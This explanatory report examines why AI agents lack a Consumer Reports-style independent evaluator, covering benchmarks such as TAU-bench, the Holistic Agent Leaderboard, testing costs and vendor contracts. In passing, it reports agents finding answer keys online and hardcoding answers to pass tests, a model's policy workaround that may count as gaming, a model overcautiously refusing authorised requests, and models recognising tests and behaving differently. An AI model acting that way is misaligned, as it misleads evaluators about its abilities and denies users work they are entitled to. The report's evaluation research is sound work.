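# Why AI agents have no independent, standardised evaluator

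## What would an independent, standardised test of an AI agent involve?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model completes a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser, a terminal or a database. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can rebook a flight, repair a program or fill in a form. Companies now sell agents for customer service, software development and office work. Buyers comparing these products must rely mostly on benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each one.

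Experts disagree on which systems count as agents. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) summarise an October 2025 Brookings Institution workshop in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* and list several rival definitions, based on tool use, on the capacity to perceive, plan and act, or on continual learning. They think it is more useful to ask what a system can do than whether it is an agent. Tool use matters most to a tester because actions leave results that can be checked, such as a changed record or a program that runs.

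Since 1936, shoppers for cars and washing machines have been able to consult Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that buys products in shops, tests them and publishes ratings that buyers can compare. Nobody does the equivalent for AI agents. The easiest way to see what it would require is to follow one agent through one task.

### One task, from start to score

The task comes from TAU-bench (short for Tool-Agent-User, and written τ-bench by Sierra), a benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses two fictional businesses, a shop and an airline. The airline has a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, a written policy, and 13 software tools for reading or changing the records. The benchmark includes 50 airline tasks.

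In one of them, a customer named Mia Li has a reservation to Los Angeles and wants to fly to San Francisco on the same day instead. A second language model plays Mia Li, following an instruction that sets out what she wants, what she will accept if she can't have it, and how she talks. The agent is given the airline's policy but not this instruction. Under the policy, the airline does not modify basic economy tickets, and it does not cancel them more than 24 hours after booking.

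The agent looks up the reservation with a tool and finds a basic economy ticket, booked at 18:00 the day before. It is 15:00 in the test, so 21 hours have passed. The agent cannot change the flight but can still cancel it. It explains this and offers to cancel the flight and book a new one. The customer chooses only to cancel. The agent calls the cancellation tool, which changes the reservation's status in the database.

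The result of that exchange depends on several pieces of software. The model is the language model, which takes in and produces text and cannot cancel anything on its own. The scaffold is the software around the model that turns its text into actions, manages its memory and determines when it stops. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. The harness is the software that runs the evaluation. It loads the database, starts the agent and the simulated customer, records what happens and collects the score. A rollout is one attempt by one agent at one task, and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and observations.

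The meaning of "harness" varies. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes the "evaluation harness" from the "agent harness", another name for the scaffold. Some researchers use "harness" to mean only the scaffold.

That leaves the grader, meaning the code, person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In TAU-bench it is code, and it ignores most of the trajectory. For each task, Yao and colleagues wrote down the correct changes to the database. The grader compares the database that the agent left behind with the one that those changes produce. It also searches the agent's messages for facts that the customer needed to hear; in one retail task, the agent must mention the sums 54.04 and 41.64. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the score is their product:

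r = r_action × r_output

An agent that cancels the right reservation but also cancels another by mistake scores 0, the same as an agent that did nothing useful. Sierra has since revised the benchmark twice but kept this rule for airline tasks. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release still checks the final database and the required facts in airline tasks, but in 40 of the 114 retail tasks a language model now also judges whether the agent satisfied certain written statements.

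A rule like this is fast and objective, but it doesn't measure the agent's conduct. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still score 1. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, also has a language model judge policy compliance, but gives that judgement zero weight in the score.

A single rollout is also weak evidence. The agent and the simulated customer both word things differently each time, so an agent can pass a task once and fail it on the next try. Yao and colleagues proposed measuring pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeded in c of n rollouts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k rollouts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The benchmark score is the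 average of these estimates over all tasks.

An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task has a success rate of 75%. Its pass^2, the estimated chance that two attempts both succeed, is 15/28, or about 54%. An older measure, pass@2, estimates the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, which is 27/28, or about 96%. A seller could truthfully advertise any of these numbers. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o, then among OpenAI's best models, solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its estimated chance of solving a task eight times out of eight was about 25%.

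### Why an agent is harder to mark than an exam

In a multiple-choice test, every candidate gets the same question and answers with one letter, which is marked against a key. Testing an agent differs in two ways, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The tester has to build a working environment with tools in it, and must also design a special check for the outcome, which is free text, code or edited files.

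Longer tasks make this worse. An agent works over many turns, and Anthropic notes that an early mistake can spread into later steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent and cannot be corrected, it will complete a 30-step task correctly only about 55% of the time. Small differences in how a tester sets up each step can therefore grow into large differences in the final score.

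Test environments can also change. A test on live websites changes whenever the sites do, so Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark builders to freeze the environment at release and to clear out leftover data before each task. TAU-bench uses an invented airline partly to get this kind of control, but its simulated customer is a commercial language model, which can change. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* notes that an earlier release called this model by a general name without a date, so the paper's experiments specify a dated version. Otherwise, two testers could run the same task months apart with different simulated customers. But real customers and websites do change, and a frozen test leaves that out. Tabassi and colleagues argue that contained benchmarks cannot replace trials in the places where people will use the agent.

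Unlike a multiple-choice question, an agent's task may have correct outcomes that the test's designers did not foresee. The TAU-bench grader works only if each task has exactly one correct final database, so Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates for ambiguity. Some ambiguous tasks still got through. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a task from the second version, TAU²-bench, in which the expected response was to refuse a change to a basic economy ticket. The model found that the policy did allow a change of cabin, so it proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights. The grader marked this as a failure. Anthropic calls the solution legitimate, and it did follow the letter of the policy. But the company has an interest in that reading, and it concedes that in other contexts such a workaround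 could count as gaming the rules. An airline might also be divided over whether to accept it.

The last difficulty is that the score depends on both the model and the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark score as depending on the model, the scaffold and the grader. A leaderboard (a public table that ranks agents or models by score) typically fixes the scaffold and the grader, then presents the result as a fact about the model. On TAU-bench, Zhang and colleagues kept the model the same and switched among the benchmark's own four scaffolds. The score changed by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking of models changed.

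They also found an extreme case in a data-collection benchmark whose scaffold did nearly all the difficult work. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. They suggest fixing such a test by either handing the decisions back to the model or relabelling the score as the performance of the whole system. Relabelling is acceptable for someone choosing an agent to buy, because they will be using the whole system.

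### How Consumer Reports tests products

Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* argues that people will need AI agents they can trust, but the organisation's method developed around physical goods. The method dates from February 1936, when New York State chartered the organisation's parent body to inform consumers and maintain laboratories, according to Consumer Reports' *Policies & Financials*.

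According to Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing*, the method begins with staff or anonymous "secret shoppers" buying every rated product at full retail price, from the places where consumers shop. The organisation accepts no samples, so makers cannot send in specially prepared units. It spends $33 million a year on product tests and bought more than 2,300 products in 2025, according to its fundraising page, *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness*.

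Staff then write a testing protocol based on government and industry standards and on tests their own specialists design to imitate ordinary use. Competing products appear in one grid, rated on the same criteria. The ratings also draw on a yearly survey, in which the organisation invites roughly 3 million members to report whether the products they own have broken and whether they would recommend them. The survey covers wear and dissatisfaction that laboratory tests miss.

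Consumer Reports chooses which products to rate and buys them in shops, so it doesn't need the makers' agreement. Under its *No Commercial Use Policy*, a company must get written consent before using a rating in its advertising, and New York law also forbids such use without consent.

Consumer Reports accepts no advertising and gets most of its money from members and donors, but it also receives money from businesses. Its fundraising page describes it as funded entirely by members and donors, which is hard to reconcile with its other pages. In *Commercial Service Partners*, Consumer Reports discloses fees from a car-buying service and commissions from online retailers, and says that retailers cannot pay for ratings or influence them. It also sells subscriptions to its data, including to manufacturers. Since 2021 it has let brands with high enough scores pay to show a "CR Recommended" mark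 in advertisements, according to Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024). Those advertisements must include a code that leads to a short review of the product's high and low points.

None of these payments buys a rating. But only recommended products can carry the mark, which gives Consumer Reports some financial incentive to recommend products. It would not tell Retail Brew what brands pay, and outsiders cannot judge how strong that incentive is.

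### Five conditions for testing agents

Carried over to AI agents, this method yields five conditions:

1. The evaluator tests the product as sold, through an ordinary customer's account.
2. It uses the same tasks and settings for every product.
3. It takes no money from makers and gives them no veto over what it publishes.
4. It publishes its methods, and its errors when it finds them.
5. It tests again when a product changes.

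The third condition is stricter than Consumer Reports' own practice. A looser version would allow payments that come after the rating and cannot affect it, and an evaluator might have to settle for that. The strict version is the better standard because an outsider can check it without judging how well an organisation separates its departments.

The first two conditions seem to conflict. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports results for the model Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. The model solved 45.9% of the tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. If "the same settings" includes the scaffold, the evaluator has to report 45.9%, the score for a setup that Claude Code's customers never use.

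A standardised test should give every agent the same tasks, starting data, simulated customers, time and spending limits, number of rollouts and grader, but run each agent on the scaffold its maker ships. Similarly, a fair test of washing machines uses the same dirty laundry in each but keeps each machine's own motor. A common scaffold makes sense for a company that wants to choose a bare model on which to build its own agent.

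The fourth condition matters more for agents than for appliances because agent tests are so easy to get wrong. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, warns on its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults. A buyer who did not know that would misread the scores on the page.

As for the fifth, Consumer Reports can retest a category about once a year, since a washing machine stays the same after purchase. An agent often runs on the seller's computers, and the seller can replace the model or the scaffold overnight. The test can change too. The March 2026 release of TAU-bench changed the scoring and some of the tasks but kept the task identifiers, so *When Should an Agent Refresh?* labels its results by release and compares them only within the same release. An evaluator of agents would need to put a product version, a test version and a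 date on every rating.

### Independent and standardised are different things

A test can easily be independent or standardised without being both. When Anthropic reported TAU²-bench results for Claude Opus 4.5, it used a public benchmark that any developer can run, but it ran the test itself, on its own product, and announced the results in a product launch. Such self-reported scores are common on this benchmark. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Airline*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, listed 20 results for the airline tasks, all self-reported and none verified.

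The benchmark also comes from inside the industry. In *𝜏³-Bench*, which announces the third version, Sierra credits its experience of building and deploying agents, and thanks Amazon and Anthropic for corrections to the tasks. The corrections probably made the test more accurate, but they also mean that companies that sell agents or models helped to write it.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 rollouts of 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. Academics, rather than the models' developers, led the project, ran everything through one harness and published all the logs. But models run through the same harness may still be tested under different conditions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses a later and larger set of the leaderboard's data, with 29,923 rollouts, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Only 9 of the 54 models appear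 on every benchmark, no single scaffold covers all nine benchmarks, and many combinations of model and scaffold are missing because rollouts are expensive. Anyone comparing two models on the leaderboard therefore has to check first that both ran with the same scaffold.

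## Who tests AI agents now?

Universities, companies, nonprofits, governments and a consumer organisation test AI agents or the models inside them. Most test models, and write for researchers, developers or officials rather than for people choosing a product. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a good place to start because its team published its costs, logs and funders' names.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

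Kapoor and colleagues, in a project led from Princeton University, built HAL because benchmarks were slow to run and their results were hard to compare. Running a benchmark one task at a time could take weeks, and setting one up could take a researcher another week. When they looked at earlier results on their nine benchmarks, they found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their chosen models with the same scaffold.

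To run on HAL's harness, an agent needs only a small function that takes a task and returns a response. The harness sends the task to a virtual machine (a simulated computer, rented from Microsoft), starts the agent there, and records every call the agent makes to a model. It also counts the tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for, and then applies the benchmark's scoring procedure. It can run hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours. The scaffold and the benchmark are separate, so a tester can swap one without rewriting the other.

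The nine benchmarks cover web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost less than $2 each on average. Running one agent through ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, compared with over $450 for Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites. The team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that running it would cost about $20,000.

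For each benchmark, HAL plots accuracy against cost and marks a "Pareto frontier" of the agents with the best accuracy at a given budget. The most expensive model reached the frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weaker model that cost less than a hundredth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.1, reached it on seven. An agent can therefore be on the frontier because it is cheap rather than accurate, so a buyer needs to look at both cost and accuracy.

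Costs can differ greatly. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold got 42.3% of tasks right for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another got 40.0% for $1,577, according to the website of Princeton University's *HAL*. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports that HAL's maintainers have since disclosed that it counted some model calls twice. That error doubled the cost in some rows, which is too small to explain a ninefold gap.

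The team also tested reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model writes to itself before it acts. They compared lower and higher settings of the same model in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. In the paper's abstract, the team describes this as more reasoning "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models was also only 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. The result is a good reason to test each setting separately, but it doesn't show that reasoning hurts agents in general.

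HAL's most useful contribution may be its inspection of logs. The team used Docent, a tool in which language models read records of agent runs and flag those that match a written description, and then checked a sample by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web-research questions, an agent found the answer key online instead of doing the research. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote a plausible answer directly into their code to get past the tests. In flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes charged the wrong credit card.

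An accuracy score shows none of this. A web benchmark gives the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's card details while trying. Some failures in the logs were also not entirely the agent's fault. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file.

### HAL's money, and its pause

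HAL's funders are Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and three Princeton programmes. OpenAI and Google also gave the project API credits, which let it use the models it was testing for free. The 2025 paper mentions only OpenAI's credits, while the website lists both companies. Nothing suggests that the credits changed a score, but they save the testers money, so HAL doesn't fully meet the condition that an evaluator take no money from makers. The website also lists contributors from three companies that sell models or agents: Microsoft (Microsoft Research), Amazon and xAI.

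HAL mostly ran models inside scaffolds that researchers had built, not inside products, and the choice of scaffold can make a large difference. In one exception, on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce the results of published research, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better after the team switched from a research scaffold to one that uses Claude Code. It scored 77.8% with the new scaffold, or 95.5% after the team corrected grading errors by hand, and they declared the benchmark solved.

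In the 2025 paper, Kapoor and colleagues planned to maintain and improve HAL over the following two years. By November 2026, Princeton University's site carried a notice that the team had paused adding new models and was working on reliability instead. The maintainers had archived the code repository in July, according to Liu. The newest model among the site's highlighted results is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Researchers can still study the logs from a leaderboard that stops for a year, but buyers can't use it to decide what to buy now.

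The reliability work asks a question that buyers also care about, which is whether an agent behaves the same way each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They used 12 measures in four groups:

- consistency across repeated attempts
- robustness to faults and rewording
- predictability, or whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail
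- safety, or how much harm its failures do

One of the consistency measures works as follows. If an agent passes a task in a fraction p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

An agent that passes six of eight attempts scores 0.25, while one that passes all eight or fails all eight scores 1, because the measure deliberately excludes how capable the agent is. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even as accuracy rose. The study may be more useful to a buyer than another accuracy ranking, but it covers two benchmarks, while HAL covered nine.

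Some of the same researchers helped to start CRUX, a group of 17 people from universities, government, civil society and industry who give an agent one long task in the real world. In the first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It made two errors, and a person had to step in for one of them. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and most of the rest went on checking its status.

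Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue for this approach in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* because a benchmark task must be precise enough to grade automatically, and developers can train their models on anything that precise. They concede that a single trial is neither standardised nor reproducible. CRUX is designed to give early warning of what agents will soon be able to do, not to help anyone choose between two of them.

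### Companies that test agents

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, comes closer to testing what customers use. Its Coding Agent Index reports software agents' scores, token use, cost and running time, according to the company's *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The Chinese edition of that page, *Coding Agent Index 方法论*, describes version 2.1, which averages three benchmarks with equal weight: 132 tasks in writing or repairing code, 66 tasks carried out in a terminal, and a set of questions about existing code. Each agent gets three attempts at every task in the first two.

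An earlier version of the index, 1.3, compared Claude Code, Cursor CLI and Opencode, all running Claude Opus 4.7, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*. This comparison is useful to buyers of coding agents because, with the same model in each product, any real difference comes from the product around it. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, the page for the newer index, lists the comparison as "coming soon". The company also changed the set of benchmarks between the two versions. Tests need to get harder as agents improve, but each change means that new scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

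Unusually, the newer page also shows how often an agent refuses a task on safety grounds and how often it would have passed but scored zero for cheating. Its cost figures are less helpful to ordinary customers because they are based on the price per token that developers charge other software companies, while many people pay for coding agents by subscription.

Artificial Analysis has a "mystery shopper" policy, according to notes on the podcast site Podverse for an interview with the company's founders. Staff register accounts that can't be traced to the company and run tests through them, in case a developer serves a different model to a known tester. Consumer Reports buys washing machines anonymously for the same reason.

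Artificial Analysis makes its money from subscriptions, at $417 a month per seat for small organisations, and from larger contracts that can include custom benchmarking. Providers can't pay for results, changes of method or a listing, according to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, but they can still be customers. Summify, a weak source because it only summarises recordings, describes AI companies as one of the firm's two main customer groups because they pay for private benchmarking. If so, outsiders have to trust Artificial Analysis to keep its paid work separate from its public ratings.

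Other commercial testers have similar ties. Vals AI publishes results for models on legal, financial and programming tasks and also sells evaluation services. Arena ranks models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. Sacra, an investment-research firm, estimates that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million in 2025. Sacra infers from this rapid growth that a few AI developers and large companies supplied much of the early revenue. A tester that depends on a few developers for its income has more to lose from an unwelcome result than one with thousands of subscribers.

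Visa, the payments company, has run a test that looks much more like a consumer magazine's. It had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and published the results on a website (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). Another AI agent played the customer. It had a list of needs, such as a 30-day return window, but volunteered only some of them, so the shopping agent had to ask the right questions to learn the rest. The shopping agent succeeded if it bought a product that met all the needs.

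The agents succeeded about 57% of the time. The two best, which ran on models from Google and Meta, reached 82%, a Claude agent 76%, and an OpenAI agent 64%. Roberts reports 15 shopping trips per agent, but no whole number out of 15 comes to 82%. The percentages fit 45 trips, or 15 for each of the three products. In that case, the top two each succeeded on only three more trips than the Claude agent, which is too few to be sure they are better.

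It is also unclear whether Visa tested finished products or agents it had assembled around each company's model, because Roberts calls the 22 entrants both "agents" and "models". Visa has an interest in the results, since it builds payment tools for shopping agents and gains if people come to trust those agents. But a success rate of 57% does little to promote the technology, which counts in the test's favour.

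### Nonprofits and government institutes

Three nonprofits strongly influence how people judge AI progress. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The CRUX researchers note that policy analysts and industry leaders have used METR's graph of time horizons to argue that AI is improving fast. Epoch AI runs models on a range of benchmarks and studies trends. The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on puzzles that people find easy to pick up, and reports the cost alongside the score.

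All three publish their methods and rely heavily on grants and donations, but none is wholly separate from the developers. METR doesn't charge developers for its evaluations but has accepted free access to their models. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI.

These groups mostly test models in scaffolds that the testers choose, which suits their aim of finding out what the technology can do. As an exception, Anson Ho at Epoch AI tested products that anyone could use, giving Claude Code and ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent) three tasks from Epoch's own work. One task was to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with 40 parameters. This trial, which the CRUX researchers include in a survey of real-world trials, is a case study rather than a rating because it covers only three tasks from one workplace.

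Governments test models mainly for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, run these tests with public funding. Developers often give them access voluntarily, sometimes before a model's release and sometimes with its safeguards switched off. Testing without safeguards shows what a malicious user could do with the model, but customers buy the version with safeguards on. Both institutes publish some findings and keep others confidential.

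This kind of access gives developers some influence even when they have no say over the published findings, because a company that dislikes one report can be slower to cooperate on the next. Someone who tests through an ordinary customer account doesn't need the company's cooperation, but can't start until the product is on sale. Shoppers lose very little by waiting until then, but it may be too late for a government worried about a dangerous release.

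### Consumer Reports and the Loyal Agents project

Consumer Reports and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab have been working towards agent ratings through a joint project, Loyal Agents. They plan an "open neutral rating service", according to the lab's *Loyal Agents*. The project's name refers to a trustee's legal duty to put a client's interests first. A loyal shopping agent would do the same for its user instead of steering them towards the shop that pays the highest commission.

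As of June 2026 that service was still a plan. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* lists no product ratings. It describes the service's aims, which include a language model to judge agents' behaviour, industry standards drawn up with companies, and ratings secured by cryptography so that nobody can forge them.

The project has produced a working test, though. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) wrote a contract setting out an agent's duties and a file listing what the user has authorised, such as spending limits and approved sellers. The agent receives both, then one of 47 requests, 40 from consumers and 7 from businesses. In one, the user wants a 55-inch television for under $800, and the agent would earn a 3% commission on certain sales. The agent passes if it discloses the commission and still recommends the best television, or if it leaves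 out the sellers that pay commission and explains why.

Seven rule-based checks look for specific behaviour, such as asking the user to confirm before a purchase. A language model, GPT-4o, then judges whether the whole response matches a description of what a loyal agent should do. The project had no finished agent of its own to test, so Greenwood used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as a stand-in. GPT-4o mini passed the final judgement on 33 of the 40 consumer requests and all 7 business ones. In most of the failures, it was too cautious and turned down requests that the user had authorised.

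These results are weak evidence of loyalty in practice. The most important check, for conflicts of interest, applied to only 3 of the 47 requests. The model could only write replies and had no shop to buy from, so the test measured what it said it would do. The same developer made both the model and its judge. Greenwood acknowledges most of these limits and presents the scores as a baseline for the method, and the report does not certify any agent.

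The partners also have not settled who would certify agents. Consumer Reports and the GliaNet Alliance, a group that promotes a similar pledge of loyalty, discussed the question at a workshop in New York. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* lists the options as Consumer Reports itself, a new professional association, or a movement like B Corp, which certifies companies for their social and environmental conduct. The participants saw a mock-up of a trustmark for loyal agents but disagreed about whether loyalty should have three levels or be a simple yes or no.

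A later Loyal Agents workshop included people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Visa, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*. Their knowledge should make a standard more workable, but their participation also means that companies that sell agents are helping to shape the standard those agents would have to meet.

Consumer Reports has got further in finance. Its Consumer Finance AI Standard sets out nine principles, with criteria and test procedures for each, which laboratories, banks and regulators can also use. Delicia Hand, who leads this work, explains the method in *Test AI, Against What?*. Testers download an app, open an account, put money in and move small amounts around, and the company doesn't know which account is theirs. One reason Hand gives for this secrecy is that language models, unlike cars, can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.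 The article doesn't rate particular products, but the method could be used to test other AI agents with little change.

### How the testers compare

The table compares these organisations against the five conditions. Consumer Reports has no agent ratings to assess, so its entry describes its plans and published procedures.

| Tester | Tests the product as sold | Same tasks and settings | No money or veto from makers | Publishes methods and errors | Retests after changes |
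|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | Rarely | Same tasks, different scaffolds | Partly: free credits | Yes, with full logs | Paused |
| Artificial Analysis | Yes, for coding agents | Yes, within one version | Partly: sells custom benchmarking | Methods | Yes, but the tests change too |
| Vals AI | Mostly models | Yes | Partly: sells evaluations | Methods; some tasks private | New models |
| Visa | Unclear | Yes | Has its own stake in agent payments | Results | One round so far |
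| METR, Epoch AI, ARC Prize | Rarely | Mostly | Partly: free access or some funding | Yes | New models, selectively |
| UK AI Security Institute, CAISI | Rarely | Varies | Public money, but often needs makers' cooperation | In part | Selected models |
| Consumer Reports | Planned | Procedures for finance | No payment for ratings | Procedures | No ratings yet |

Coding agents are the best tested, because a tester can install several, give them the same programming tasks and check the results automatically. Customer-service agents are much harder to test this way. A company such as Sierra sets up its agent for each client, using that client's policies and records, so an outside tester has no standard product to buy.

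## Why has no consumer-report-style evaluator emerged?

Cost is the easiest obstacle to measure, because HAL published what it spent. Sellers also make evaluation harder by changing their products often, and some forbid customers to publish test results. Experts disagree about what an agent is, and many companies would rather test agents on their own work than read a public rating.

### The cost of a round of tests

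The rollouts that Kapoor and colleagues ran for HAL cost about $1.84 each on average. As an illustration, suppose an evaluator tested 30 products on 500 tasks and gave each product five attempts at each task:

30 × 500 × 5 = 75,000 rollouts

75,000 × $1.84 = $138,000

Repeating the round every month would cost about $1.7 million a year. These figures cover only computing, not staff, product subscriptions or the work of writing 500 good tasks.

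Five hundred tasks is a reasonable number. If a product succeeds on 60% of them with one attempt at each, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. With far fewer tasks, the evaluator could not tell products of similar quality apart, which was the problem with Visa's shopping test. The repeated attempts show whether a product behaves consistently.

Costs vary widely around the $1.84 average. Princeton University lists one run of 50 airline tasks at $11.36, or 23 cents a task, and one run of 50 programming tasks at $1,351, or $27 a task. At those prices, the same 75,000 rollouts would cost about $17,000 or about $2 million. Longer tasks cost even more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running one agent on PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers, at about $9,500.

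Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing needed for fixed-question benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking the models in nearly the same order. The best method so far for agents keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts passed. It saves only a factor of 2 to 3.5, which would bring the illustrative round down to between $40,000 and $69,000. Because the method drops the easiest and hardest tasks, it preserves the agents' ranking but not their success rates, and a buyer also wants to know how often the best agent fails.

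Cost alone can't explain why no large organisation tests AI agents the way Consumer Reports tests products. Consumer Reports spends $33 million a year on product tests, or about $14,000 for each product it buys. One illustrative round of agent tests costs $4,600 per product, and would still cost less than that if staff costs doubled it. Monthly rounds would cost about $55,000 per product per year, nearly four times what Consumer Reports spends per product, but the yearly total of $1.7 million is only about 5% of its testing budget. Hugging Face argues that academics, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits, which is plausible for those groups.

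### Who would pay

A published rating is what economists call a public good, because one person can use it without using it up, and it is hard to keep from people who haven't paid. A company choosing an agent for a thousand employees might save far more than $138,000 by choosing well, but it would save just as much if a competitor paid for the tests.

Consumer Reports gets around this by spreading its costs over millions of members, who also want ratings of cars and washing machines. A new organisation that rated only agents would have no such membership. It could seek funding from the sellers, who already buy private testing from some of the companies that publish scores, but it would then depend on the firms it rates.

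Grants are the other obvious source of funding, but Tabassi and colleagues think they are unlikely to sustain outside evaluators on their own and call for experiments with other ways to fund them. HAL's team attributed its pause to a change of research focus rather than a lack of money, so the pause doesn't clearly show that grants are insufficient.

Some of the money a shared evaluator would need is already being spent on separate tests. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run overlapping tests on the same models, because almost nobody publishes detailed results in a form that others can reuse. A shared evaluator could save them money, but someone would have to persuade them to fund it together, when each would prefer to let the others pay.

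### Products that change after the test

Sellers can change an agent overnight, and some contracts explicitly allow this. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for its coding product Cursor allow the company to change or withdraw any part of the service without notice.

Testers have already run into this problem. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replaced a model without changing its name or telling anyone. They also found that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, could by default supply versions of a model with different numerical precision under the same name. OpenAI also removed a setting from two of its models, which broke several scaffolds. A tester who missed that change might have blamed the agents for the failures.

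These changes affect buyers too. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that some companies kept running old models alongside new ones because their agents' instructions and tests depended on how the old model behaved. A newer model can therefore make a particular agent worse, so an evaluator can't assume that an agent will perform at least as well as it was rated last month.

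Ratings of fast-changing products are more expensive and go out of date sooner, but they are still feasible. The evaluator could run the full 500 tasks once a year and a sample of 50 in each of the other eleven months. At HAL's average price, this would cost about $290,000 a year, compared with $1.7 million for running the full test every month. A sample of 50 would miss small changes, but it should catch a serious decline, and the evaluator could then repeat the full test.

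### Contracts that restrict testing

Subscribers to an AI agent have to accept the seller's terms, some of which rule out the kind of testing that Consumer Reports does. Someone who buys a washing machine, by contrast, owns it and can do what they like with it.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, lets customers test the product, but its *Master Services Agreement* (2026) forbids them to "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". Salesforce, which sells agents for customer service and sales, prohibits the testing itself. Its *Main Services Agreement* (2026) bars anyone from using its services to monitor their performance or for other "benchmarking or competitive purposes". An earlier version of the agreement contained the same sentence, so the clause is not a response to any recent test of Salesforce's agents.

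Anysphere is more permissive and lets its customers share benchmark results if they include everything others need to replicate the tests. This condition is reasonable and would improve many published benchmarks. But an evaluator that keeps its tasks secret so that developers can't train on them could not meet it without revealing them.

These clauses don't stop all testing. Artificial Analysis has published results for Cursor's agent, and Anysphere concedes that its restrictions apply only as far as the law allows. The clauses probably matter most to small testers who can't afford a legal dispute, and to anyone who wants to test business software, which often requires a signed order rather than an anonymous sign-up.

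A seller can also close the tester's account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. It also describes companies suspending people who reported flaws. The paper concerns safety research, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave and can look like attackers. An evaluator that asks an agent to book a flight is less likely to look like an attacker, but it has no more protection if the seller dislikes the result.

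Developers have recently become more willing to give selected outsiders access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes commitments by major AI companies to open their operations to outside safety evaluators. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such evaluators, and describes doubts about how independent the evaluators are.

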